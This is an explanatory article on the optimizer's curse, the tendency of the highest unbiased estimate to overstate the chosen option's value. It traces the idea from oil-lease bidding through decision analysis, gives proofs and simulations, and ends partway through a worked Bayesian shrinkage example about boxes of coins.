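# The optimizer's curse: why the act with the highest estimated value disappoints

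## Choosing acts by their estimated value

When an agent estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average higher than the option's true value, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of ten health programmes. It commissions a study of each, and the studies predict 131, 118, 114, 107, 103, 96, 93, 88, 79 and 71 lives saved. The foundation funds the first programme and later finds that it saved only about 100 lives, even though nobody slanted the study. Any of the ten programmes would have saved about 100 lives, and the ten predictions average 100, so they were accurate as a group. But each prediction was too high or too low, and by choosing the highest one, the foundation also chose the one with the largest upward error.

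Real programmes differ in merit, so a high figure is partly a sign of a good programme and partly a sign of a lucky study. An auditor who checked each of the ten studies would find no fault in their methods, because the excess comes from how the foundation used them. The foundation's approach seems reasonable at first. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, the blogger titotal presents estimating each option and picking the top one as "the obvious thing to do".

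### True values, estimates and disappointment

The true value of an act (μ) is what the act is worth by the standard in question. Smith and Winkler (2006) had business decisions in mind when they named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In the pages that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, they describe the true value as the expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, a company might pay $50,000 for a study of a question that would take millions to settle properly. On this definition, the eventual outcome can differ from the true value, since a programme with an expected value of 100 lives may by chance save 90 or 110. Those differences cancel out over many decisions, so they don't add to the average disappointment.

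The agent has an estimate, Y = μ + ε, of an act's true value μ, where ε is the error. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero for any given true value. If the foundation could repeat an unbiased study of one programme many times with fresh data, the results would average to that programme's true value. Unbiasedness describes each study before anyone compares it with the others.

Post-decision disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen act minus its true value, or 31 lives in the example. Over many such decisions, the foundation's disappointment would average zero if it picked programmes at random, but it averages more than zero when the foundation picks the programme with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler put this average at 1.54 times the standard deviation (the typical size) of the estimation errors when there are ten equally good options and the errors are normally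 distributed.

In *The optimizer’s curse*, Gelman (2026) warns against taking "curse" to mean a bad decision. The agent's forecast is too optimistic, but the choice may still be the best one available. The foundation, for example, had no better programme to fund. Whether taking the highest estimate can also lead to a worse act depends largely on whether some estimates are less reliable than others.

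The curse affects act consequentialism, the ethical view that the right act is the one with the best consequences among those available. Under this view, the right act depends on μ, which nobody can observe when deciding what to do. In practice an agent can only list some acts, estimate the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest estimate, which is the procedure that produces the curse. Someone who followed it conscientiously for a lifetime should expect to have done less good than they had estimated.

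That shortfall matters most when something else depends on the estimate. If the foundation cancels an existing grant, or a person breaks a promise, because the predicted benefit outweighs the cost, the inflated part of the prediction counts towards that decision. Some consequentialists prefer that agents follow rules instead of calculating case by case, partly because they distrust such predictions. The definitions so far also assume that the agent is estimating the right thing. If the foundation ranked programmes by the number of patients treated, it would also face Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

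### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea entered the research literature through the oil business. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published a paper on sealed bids for drilling rights. Their job, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They started by asking why the industry had earned so little in the Gulf of Mexico, which held plenty of oil and gas. Excluding the cheap land from before 1950, investment there had paid less than a local credit union.

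They attributed this to selection. Each company estimates the oil under a tract with some error, and the highest bidder wins the tract, so a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates may therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bid on but too high for the ones it won. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper in *Operations Research*, quotes this hypothesis in full and derives it from a more general model.

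The lease records, which Thaler (1988) reviews in *The Winner's Curse*, fit the explanation but don't prove it. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, which shows how widely the bidders disagreed. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen later calculated the returns on 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969. They found that 62% of the leases were dry and that the average loss per lease was $192,128 in present value. They attributed the poor returns in the earliest sales to excessive enthusiasm about how much oil there was, which is ordinary optimism and not necessarily an effect of selection. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analysed the same sales with a different discount rate and different oil prices, and found that the companies made money. But 12 of the 18 main bidders in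 their data would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

In 1974, Keith Brown observed that this kind of disappointment can occur without rival bidders. A firm that considers many capital projects and adopts a few will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if its projections are unbiased across the complete set. Brown called this an "apparent bias" in his title. The firm never learns how the rejected projects would have turned out, so it can check only the forecasts for the projects it adopted, which selection has biased upward.

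Managers notice the pattern and tend to blame people for it. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. About 37% considered the overstatement intentional, and 36% attributed it to inexperience. Selection alone would produce overstated forecasts among adopted projects. Intent and inexperience may still contribute, and a firm that keeps records only of the projects it adopted cannot easily tell how much of the excess comes from each source.

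In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March extended the point to organizations. They defined "postdecision surprise" as the realized value minus the estimate, so that disappointment is a negative surprise, and showed that it should be negative on average when uncertainty is large or there are many alternatives. Thaler illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations. So disappointment is not evidence that the department should have interviewed fewer people.

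In 2006 Smith and Winkler combined these ideas and applied them to decision analysis, which builds explicit models of a choice and ranks the alternatives by expected value. They argued that the field had not properly understood the effect, and that the effect might help explain why executives are sceptical of the analyses their staff present. An executive who has seen a series of recommended projects fall short has good reason to expect the same of others, even if every analyst was competent and honest. Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, an approach they called "disciplined skepticism".

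Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the same problem independently and published a year later. They consider a plan with many contingencies, where the agent will choose between two options in each. If the agent always takes the option with the higher estimated payoff, and then uses those same estimates to value the whole plan, the plan will look better than it is. Many small choices between two options are therefore enough to distort the total, even if the agent never faces a long list of alternatives.

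### The winner's curse, regression to the mean and the unilateralist's curse

Capen and his colleagues were describing what economists now call the winner's curse. Many bidders each estimate the value of one object, and the highest bidder wins it. In the optimizer's curse, a single agent estimates the values of many acts and chooses among them. Thaler distinguishes two ways for a winner to be unlucky. The object may be worth less than the winner paid, or merely less than the winner expected. Only the second has a direct counterpart in the optimizer's curse, because overestimating an act does not raise the price the agent pays for it.

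Max Bazerman and William Samuelson produced the winner's curse in 48 classroom auctions of jars filled with coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. To avoid overpaying, a bidder has to reason about how many rivals there are and how they will bid, whereas an optimizer already has all the relevant estimates.

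Regression to the mean is more general than the optimizer's curse, because it occurs even with a single project and no choice to make. A project may look unusually profitable because it is better than average or because the error in its estimate is positive. Rasmusen explains that a high estimate should raise the probability we assign to both. A second, independent estimate of the same project would therefore probably be lower than the first, though still above the average for all projects. The reverse is true of projects that look unusually bad, but firms reject those and rarely learn that they underestimated them.

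Unlike regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse requires a selection. If only one act is under consideration, an unbiased estimate of its value is right on average, although an unusually high estimate would still tend to fall on a second measurement. But the curse does not require a population of projects with an average to regress to, as regression to the mean does. Smith and Winkler's result holds for any fixed set of true values.

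In the unilateralist's curse, the selection is among agents, any one of whom could carry out the same act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases them. All the agents in their model want what is best for everyone and make unbiased estimates, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts.

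If the true value of the act is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging it worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about half. The result can be a wrong act as well as an inflated forecast, even if each agent considers only one act. Sharing their estimates would help, as would a rule that leaves the decision to the group.

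### More acts, finer estimates

The people in these cases chose from fairly short lists: ten health programmes, the tracts in a lease sale, a season's job candidates. A computer can compare far more acts, and can distinguish acts that a person would treat as one. It may also estimate each act's value more accurately. A longer list makes it more likely that the highest estimate contains a large upward error, while more accurate estimates make the errors smaller.

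The effect has been familiar in artificial intelligence for some time. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a passage about it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. One reader who commented on Muehlhauser's post hoped that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have less of a problem with the effect than people do. Another thought the problem would probably be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

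Neither reader offered a calculation, and the definitions alone don't show whether an agent that compares more acts, in finer detail, avoids the optimizer's curse or suffers more from it.

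## Why the highest estimate is too high, and when it picks a worse act

A short proof shows that, in nearly every realistic case, an agent that picks the act with the highest estimated value will on average overestimate that act's value. It takes longer to determine whether the agent could have chosen better with the same information.

### The proof

Take a fixed list of acts with unbiased estimates. Call the act with the highest estimate the chosen act, and the act with the highest true value the best act. The agent doesn't know which act is best, but the proof requires only that there is one. It has three steps:

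1. The chosen act's estimate is at least as high as the best act's estimate, because it is the highest on the list.
2. The best act's estimate averages out to the best act's true value, because the estimate is unbiased.
3. The best act's true value is at least as high as the chosen act's true value, because no act is worth more than the best one.

So the chosen act's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. In symbols, with c for the chosen act, b for the best act and E for the average over many rounds of estimation:

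E[Y_c] ≥ E[Y_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c]

We average the chosen act's true value because a new round of estimates may put a different act on top. Ben-Haim gives the proof in nearly this form. The proof doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or equally accurate estimates.

Every estimate can be right on average even though the highest one is too high on average. This can look like a contradiction, and it confused a statistically trained reader who commented on *The optimizer's curse* "for a long while". Unbiasedness applies to an act named in advance, such as the malaria programme. The programme with the highest estimate may be the malaria programme in one round and the vaccination programme in the next, and each is more likely to come out on top when its estimate is too high.

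Suppose two acts are each worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate averages 0. But if the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies pick the best version of a product from an experiment, derives the same effect from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a function that curves upward, as the maximum does, is at least the function of the averages.

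### When the disappointment is zero

The proof allows for an average disappointment of exactly zero. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, showed that the average of the highest estimate equals the true value of the best act only if that act is certain to have the highest estimate. If several acts tie for best, all of them must be certain to share the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's earlier theorem did not cover ties.

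Suppose a foundation's studies are never off by more than 10 lives, and one programme saves over 20 more lives than any other. That programme always has the highest estimate, so choosing the highest estimate is the same as choosing that programme in advance, and the foundation isn't disappointed on average. With independent normal errors, there is always some disappointment on average, because any act could have the highest estimate. But it may be negligible. With two acts whose true values differ by ten standard deviations of the error, the average disappointment is less than a billionth of a standard deviation.

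Errors that the acts share don't contribute either. In the example with two acts worth 0, suppose the two errors are always equal. Both estimates are too high half of the time and too low the other half, so the higher one averages 0. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high in every round and the average rises to 1. Smith and Winkler expected positively correlated errors to be common. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others.

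When the errors are normal, with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, only the part of the error that the plans don't share affects their ranking. That part has standard deviation σ√(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the average disappointment compared with uncorrelated errors. The forecast for the chosen plan still contains the shared error, so it can be far off on any one occasion.

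### Two parts of the disappointment

Berman and colleagues split the disappointment into two parts. Suppose the foundation funds a programme with an estimate of 131 lives that really saves 100, while another programme on the list would have saved 110. The disappointment is 31 lives. Of these, 21 are the amount by which the top estimate exceeds the value of the best programme, which might be called the overshoot. The other 10 are the regret, the amount by which the chosen programme falls short of the best one. In general:

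disappointment = (Y_c − μ_b) + (μ_b − μ_c) = overshoot + regret

The overshoot can be negative in a single decision, but the proof shows that its average is never negative. The regret is never negative, even in a single decision. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the whole disappointment, whereas decision theorists usually use it only for the loss from not having taken the best act.

The whole disappointment matters to someone who plans a budget around the forecast. Only the regret harms the people the programme serves, because a forecast of 131 instead of 100 doesn't change how many lives the programme saves.

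### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, all n acts have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The average disappointment is then κ(n)·σ, where κ(n) is the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.85σ for three acts and 0.56σ for two, so the effect is sizeable even in a choice between two acts.

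To calculate κ(n) for other lists, start with the chance that one draw falls below some value x, written Φ(x). The chance that all n draws fall below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself n times. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

κ(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density, and the integral runs over all values of x. It has no simple closed form for large n, but a computer can evaluate it easily. The result grows slowly with n, and going from 10 acts to 1,000 only about doubles κ, from 1.54 to 3.24.

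An overestimate quickly becomes almost certain as the number of acts grows. With ten equally good acts, the highest estimate is too low only if all ten estimates are too low, which happens about once in 1,024 decisions.

Machine learning has the same problem when researchers try many settings of an algorithm and report the best score. Van Hasselt cites an experiment in which Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon tested a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. The lowest error rate they measured across various settings was 41.7%, so a reader who saw only that figure would think the classifier had learned something.

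For a given set of errors, disappointment is greatest when all the acts are equally good. The disappointment is the chosen act's error, meaning its estimated value minus its true value. If the acts are equally good, the one with the highest estimate always has the largest error. If they differ, a better act with a smaller error may have the highest estimate, which makes the disappointment smaller.

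Van Hasselt quotes a bound, due to Terje Aven, on how far the average maximum of several estimates can exceed the highest true value. The bound doesn't require normally distributed errors. If n errors have the same standard deviation σ, the average disappointment is at most σ√(n−1). For ten acts that is 3σ, about twice the figure for normal errors. For 1,000 acts it is 31.6σ, almost ten times the figure for normal errors, so the shape of the error distribution matters much more on long lists.

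### Acts that differ in value

Smith and Winkler also simulated three acts with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, each estimated with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The disappointments they first published were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, and they published corrected figures in a correction to the article (Smith and Winkler 2007). Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old figures.

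The old figures are still useful because they measure how far, on average, the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best act. At Δ = 1, for example, the highest of the three estimates averages about 1.22 and the best act is worth 1, so the average excess is 0.22, which Smith and Winkler originally published as the disappointment. Subtracting the old figures from the corrected ones therefore gives the average regret, up to rounding.

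| Spacing Δ | Disappointment (corrected) | Disappointment (as first published) | Difference (average regret) | Chance of choosing the best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

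The disappointment falls steadily as the acts' true values move apart, but the regret rises before it falls. The agent often picks the wrong act when the values are nearly equal, but it loses little by doing so, and it seldom makes the larger mistakes that are possible when the values are far apart. The average regret is greatest when the spacing is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the error.

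At Δ = 2 the agent finds the best act 92% of the time. The correct figure for its disappointment is about four times the published 0.05, and roughly three-quarters of it is regret. The agent therefore has less reason to trust its forecast than the published figure implied.

The expected disappointment depends on the acts' true values, so an agent that doesn't know them can't tell how much to subtract from its top estimate. The right amount is 0.85 if the acts are equally good and 0.21 if they are two standard deviations apart. Van Hasselt reviews proofs that, for normal and many other distributions, no formula based on the estimates alone gives an unbiased estimate of the best act's value for every possible set of true values. A correction therefore needs an assumption about how much the acts differ.

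### More acts, more disappointment and better choices

One such assumption is that the true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. We measure each value relative to the average act, so the average is 0. Each estimate is the act's true value plus an independent normal error, with the same standard deviation σ for all acts. We want to know the true value of the act with the highest of n estimates.

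The variances of the true values and the errors add up, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The highest of them therefore averages:

average top estimate = √(τ² + σ²) · κ(n)

Part of this is real value and part is error. When two independent normal quantities with averages of zero add up to a known total, the expected contribution of each is proportional to its variance. The share of an estimate that reflects true value is therefore the reliability, r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). This holds for the chosen act too, because the agent selected it by looking only at the estimates. Multiplying the average top estimate by r, and by 1 − r for the remainder, gives:

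average true value of the chosen act = τ² · κ(n) / √(τ² + σ²)

average disappointment = σ² · κ(n) / √(τ² + σ²)

The best act on the list has an average true value of τ·κ(n), which gives a standard for judging the choice. If τ and σ are both 1, the reliability is one half and the figures are:

| Number of acts | Top estimate | True value of the chosen act | Disappointment | True value of the best act |
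|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, a longer list increases the disappointment and the true value of the chosen act by the same factor. Half of the winning estimate's lead over the average act is error, whether the agent compares 3 acts or 1,000. This result depends on the normal distribution, and some other error distributions give very different results.

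Suppose health programmes save 100 lives on average, and that both the true values and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 lives. If a foundation compares ten programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will expect to save 122 lives on average but actually save 111. If it compares 1,000 programmes, it will expect to save 146 and actually save 123. The larger search saves 12 more lives on average, but the gap between the estimate and the result grows from 11 lives to 23.

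The regret also grows with the number of programmes. The best of ten would save about 115 lives and the best of 1,000 about 132, so the foundation's choice saves about 4 fewer lives than the best programme in the small search and 9 or 10 fewer in the large one. But however long the list is, the choice achieves √r, or about 71%, of the best programme's advantage over the average.

### The objection that the curse does no harm

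These figures support the objection that the disappointment doesn't matter, because the foundation saved more lives after the larger search even though it was more disappointed. If an analyst added 50 lives to every estimate, all the forecasts would be badly wrong, but the foundation would fund the same programme. A system that could only rank two programmes, without estimating the value of either, would have no forecast to be disappointed by, and it might still make the same choices.

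The objection is correct when errors are normal, independent and equally large. Each act's expected true value, given its estimate, is then r times the estimate. Since r is the same for every act, the act with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value. The agent should therefore still choose that act, but lower its forecast of the act's value.

A version of this result holds without assumptions about how the true values vary. *Minimax‑regret treatment rules with many treatments* (Masten, 2023) builds on theorems that Raghu Raj Bahadur, Leo Goodman and Erich Lehmann proved between 1950 and 1966. They judged each rule for choosing among treatments by its largest average regret across all possible sets of true values. If the estimates are normal with equal variances, no rule has a smaller largest average regret than taking the highest estimate.

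Berman and colleagues found much the same in simulated experiments. They compared several corrections with the uncorrected method, which picks the treatment with the highest average and uses that average as the forecast. One correction, cross-fitting, uses one part of the data to pick a treatment and another to estimate its value. Cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected method had the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all. Regret depends only on which treatment the agent picks, so using all the data to pick helps. A correction that improves the forecast may therefore make the choice slightly worse.

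But the objection fails when the agent compares the act with the highest estimate to something whose value it knows more precisely. Berman and colleagues describe companies that test new designs against a "champion", a design they already use and have refined. Similarly, suppose the foundation already funds a programme known to save 115 lives and considers ten new ones from the population described above. If it takes the estimates at face value, it switches whenever the best new estimate exceeds 115.

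But only half of a new programme's apparent lead over the average is real. A programme with an estimate of 120 will on average save 110 lives, so switching to it would save 5 fewer. Switching saves more lives on average only if the estimate exceeds 130. The highest of ten estimates falls between 115 and 130 about 63% of the time, so in most such decisions the foundation would drop a good programme for one it should expect to be worse. Each new estimate is unbiased, and the foundation has ranked the new programmes as well as it could. Its mistake is to treat an uncertain figure as equivalent to a reliable one.

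### When some estimates are less reliable than others

The same problem arises within a list if the errors differ in size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives an extreme example. Five acts are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard error of $100. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are normally distributed.

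The highest estimate among the good acts will be close to $12. A bad act beats that if its estimate is more than about $32 too high, which is only a third of a standard deviation. Each bad act has a 37% chance of this. The chance that all five fall short is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so the agent takes a bad act about 90% of the time. On average it expects about $99 and gets about −$17. An agent that picked at random would average −$5.

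In this case the disappointment comes with a worse choice, and looking at more acts makes the choice worse still. The following figures keep the two kinds of act in equal numbers and vary only the length of the list:

| Acts of each kind | Chance of taking a bad act | Average true value of the chosen act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | −$1.5 |
| 2 | 61% | −$8.4 |
| 5 | 90% | −$17.1 |
| 50 | almost 100% | −$20.0 |

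With one act of each kind, the agent does better by following its estimates than by choosing at random, which would get it −$5 on average. With two of each, it would do better choosing at random. With fifty of each, it almost always picks one of the worst acts available. A longer list barely raises the highest estimate among the good acts, because their estimates are all close to $10, but it makes a very large overestimate among the bad acts more likely.

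The maximizer does worse than chance in this example because the acts that are hard to estimate are also much worse than the others. But unequal errors can lead to a worse choice even when the hard-to-estimate acts are just as good on average.

Suppose a foundation has five established programmes and five speculative ones. All ten come from a population that saves 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The studies of established programmes have a standard error of 5 lives, and those of speculative programmes a standard error of 20. The formulas of the normal model give the average result for the top programme in each group:

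| | Top estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of five established programmes | 113 | 110 |
| Best-looking of five speculative programmes | 126 | 105 |

The foundation compares these two finalists and picks the one with the higher estimate, which is a speculative programme about four times out of five. It saves about 108 lives on average, compared with 100 if it picked at random and 110 if it had never looked at the speculative programmes. Adding five options that are as good as the existing ones therefore reduces the average by two lives per decision.

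The speculative studies contain some information, and an agent that allowed for their unreliability could gain from them. Such an agent should expect 80% of an established programme's estimated lead over the average to be real, but only 20% of a speculative programme's. It should therefore expect an established programme with an estimate of 110 to save 108 lives, and a speculative one with an estimate of 130 to save only 106. This discounting reverses the order of the two programmes, which never happens when all estimates are equally reliable.

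Unequal errors are common because evidence accumulates unevenly. Hospitals have used some treatments on thousands of patients and others on a handful. Masten calculated how this affects the rule of choosing the treatment with the highest observed success rate. With one patient on each of two treatments, the rule's average regret in the worst case is 12.5 percentage points of success. With one patient on one treatment and twenty on the other, the worst case rises to 19.2 points, even though the decision maker has more data.

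In a case close to the worst one, a treatment tested on one patient works 46% of the time, and a treatment tested on twenty patients works 92% of the time. In 46% of trials the single patient recovers, so the weaker treatment has an observed success rate of 100%. The better treatment can match that only if all twenty of its patients recover, and usually at least one doesn't. The decision maker then gives everyone the weaker treatment, which works half as often.

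Dividing the patients evenly between the treatments reduces the worst-case regret. With six patients, it is 14.3 points if five get one treatment and one gets the other, but 7.1 points if each treatment gets three. If the data are already uneven, the decision maker can change the rule instead. Masten also tested a rule that moves each success rate towards 50%, and moves it further when it comes from fewer patients. With one patient on one treatment and twenty on the other, this rule reduced the worst-case regret from 19.2 points to 11.1.

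## Bayesian shrinkage, step by step

Masten's adjusted rule moved a success rate further towards 50% when it came from fewer patients. Smith and Winkler's remedy does the same for any kind of value, and uses probability theory to work out how far each estimate should move. In the passages that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, the agent takes four steps:

1. It states a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of the acts before it sees the estimates.
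2. It states how accurate each estimate is, as a distribution of estimates for any given true value.
3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution for the true values in light of the estimates.
4. It ranks the acts by their posterior means (the averages of those distributions), takes the highest, and uses that figure as its forecast.

A foundation might base its prior on the results of past programmes and judge the accuracy of each estimate by the study's reported standard error.

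### Deriving the formula

Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate Y has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value μ by the probability of getting the estimate Y if μ were correct. The product is proportional to:

exp[ −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (Y − μ)²/2σ² ]

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean is the value of μ at which the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (Y − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives:

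posterior mean = (σ²m + τ²Y)/(τ² + σ²) = m + r(Y − m)

Here r is the reliability, τ²/(τ² + σ²). The agent keeps the fraction r of the estimate's distance from the prior mean and discards the rest, which is why statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. A perfect study has a reliability of 1 and needs no adjustment, while a study with almost no information has a reliability close to 0 and leaves the forecast near the prior mean. The posterior variance, (1 − r)τ², measures how uncertain the agent should remain.

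We can apply the formula to the earlier comparison of an established programme with a speculative one. The prior has a mean of 100 lives and a standard deviation of 10.

| | Established programme | Speculative programme |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 110 | 130 |
| Standard error of the study | 5 | 20 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | 108 | 106 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 4.5 | 8.9 |

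The speculative programme would need an estimate of 140 to match the established one after shrinkage. The foundation should fund the established programme, but without much confidence that it is better. The difference between the two true values has a posterior mean of 2 lives and a standard deviation of 10, so there is a 42% chance that the speculative programme would save more lives.

Shrinkage changes the forecasts but not the ranking of the programmes when the studies are equally reliable and the programmes share the same prior mean. If the prior mean differs between kinds of programme, shrinkage can change the ranking even when the studies are equally reliable.

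### Why the average disappointment is zero

If the prior and the error model are right, an agent that follows the four steps is not disappointed on average. Write Y for the whole list of estimates and M_i(Y) for the posterior mean of act i given that list. The proof is short:

1. The agent chooses by looking only at the estimates, so once the list Y is fixed, so is the chosen act c.
2. Given Y, the average true value of any act i is M_i(Y), by the definition of a posterior mean. This includes the chosen act.
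3. The forecast M_c(Y) therefore equals the chosen act's average true value for every possible list, and so it does on average over all lists.

In symbols, E[M_c(Y) − μ_c] = 0. The proof doesn't assume normality or independence, and it would hold even for an agent that took the act with the second-highest posterior mean. The reason to take the act with the highest is that, for any given list of estimates, it has the highest expected true value, so no other rule that uses the same estimates does better on average.

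In the earlier example with five established and five speculative programmes, a foundation that ranks all ten by posterior mean saves about 111 lives on average, compared with 108 if it funds the programme with the highest estimate and 110 if it ignores the speculative programmes. Including the speculative programmes helps a little when the foundation ranks by posterior mean, because it then funds one only if its estimate is high enough to make up for its unreliability.

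Choosing the act with the highest posterior mean doesn't bring the optimizer's curse back. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, while the posterior means are right on average for a given list of estimates, which is what the agent has when it chooses. One reader who commented on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so choosing the highest of them brings back the same problem. Another reader quoted Smith and Winkler explaining why it doesn't.

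For a given true value, posterior means are biased. An established programme that saves 120 lives gets estimates that average 120, but posterior means that average only 116. The guarantee holds over the long run of decisions that the prior describes, not for each set of true values. Suppose τ and σ are both 10, and in one decision all ten programmes are worth exactly 100. The highest posterior mean will average about 108, so the foundation should expect the chosen programme to save about 8 fewer lives than its posterior mean. Other decisions, in which the programmes differ more than usual, offset this shortfall.

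### Dawid's selection paradox

The formula doesn't contain the number of acts, so an estimate of 130 leads to the same posterior mean whether it was the only estimate or the highest of a thousand. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that this is a general feature of Bayesian inference. The posterior already takes all the data into account, so a Bayesian who picks the largest estimate doesn't correct it further for having been picked. Non-Bayesian statisticians generally hold that selection does require a correction.

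Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with simulated drug screening. Each run had ten drugs, whose true effects came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Senn measured each effect with an error variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. In 500 runs he picked a drug at random, and in another 500 he selected the one with the highest measurement. The selected drugs had larger measured and true effects than the random ones. But an extra unit of measured effect went with about the same extra true effect in both groups, 0.20 units among the selected drugs and 0.19 among the random ones.

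A longer list still leads to a larger correction because it produces a higher top estimate. On average, the correction equals the disappointment under the normal model for a list of that length.

A referee told Senn that the result is not a paradox, since it is perfectly logical from a Bayesian point of view. Senn replied that the result depends on a strong assumption. An agent that states a fixed mean and standard deviation for its prior treats the population of acts as fully known. The other nine drugs are then just more draws from that population, so their measurements provide no information about the tenth.

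He contrasts this with a case in which the drugs belong to one chemical class whose average effect is also uncertain. Suppose a drug measures 3, the other drugs in its class average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. With a fixed prior centred on 0, the posterior mean is 2, however many other drugs there are. If the agent instead believes that all drugs in a class are equally effective, and the class has 100 of them, the posterior mean falls to about 1.0. If the agent attributes 90% of the prior variance to differences within classes, the posterior mean is about 2.2. When the class average is uncertain, the other measurements affect the posterior mean, but it still makes no difference whether the drug measured highest of the 100.

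Dawid's argument also requires the agent to use all the data on which the selection was based. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that tests the same change to its recommender system several times and estimates the effect only from the tests that met its criteria for launch. That company needs a further correction because it has left out the results of the other tests. It would not need one if it tested many different changes once each and launched those that met the criteria.

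### Learning the prior from the estimates

Agents rarely know m and τ in advance, but they can estimate both from a list of estimates. The average of the list is an estimate of m. Its variance reflects both differences in true value and errors, and equals τ² + σ² on average, so subtracting the known error variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes.

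The ten health programmes in the opening example had estimates from 71 to 131, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 337. If each study had a standard error of 18 lives, errors alone would produce a variance of 324. That leaves only 13 for real differences between the programmes, which makes the reliability about 0.04. The foundation should then cut its forecast for the top programme from 131 lives to 101, which is close to the true value of about 100 for all ten programmes.

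A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which the choice changes too. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each box's label shows the number of coins plus an error. The first box is labelled 50, with zero error. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each error is the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins.

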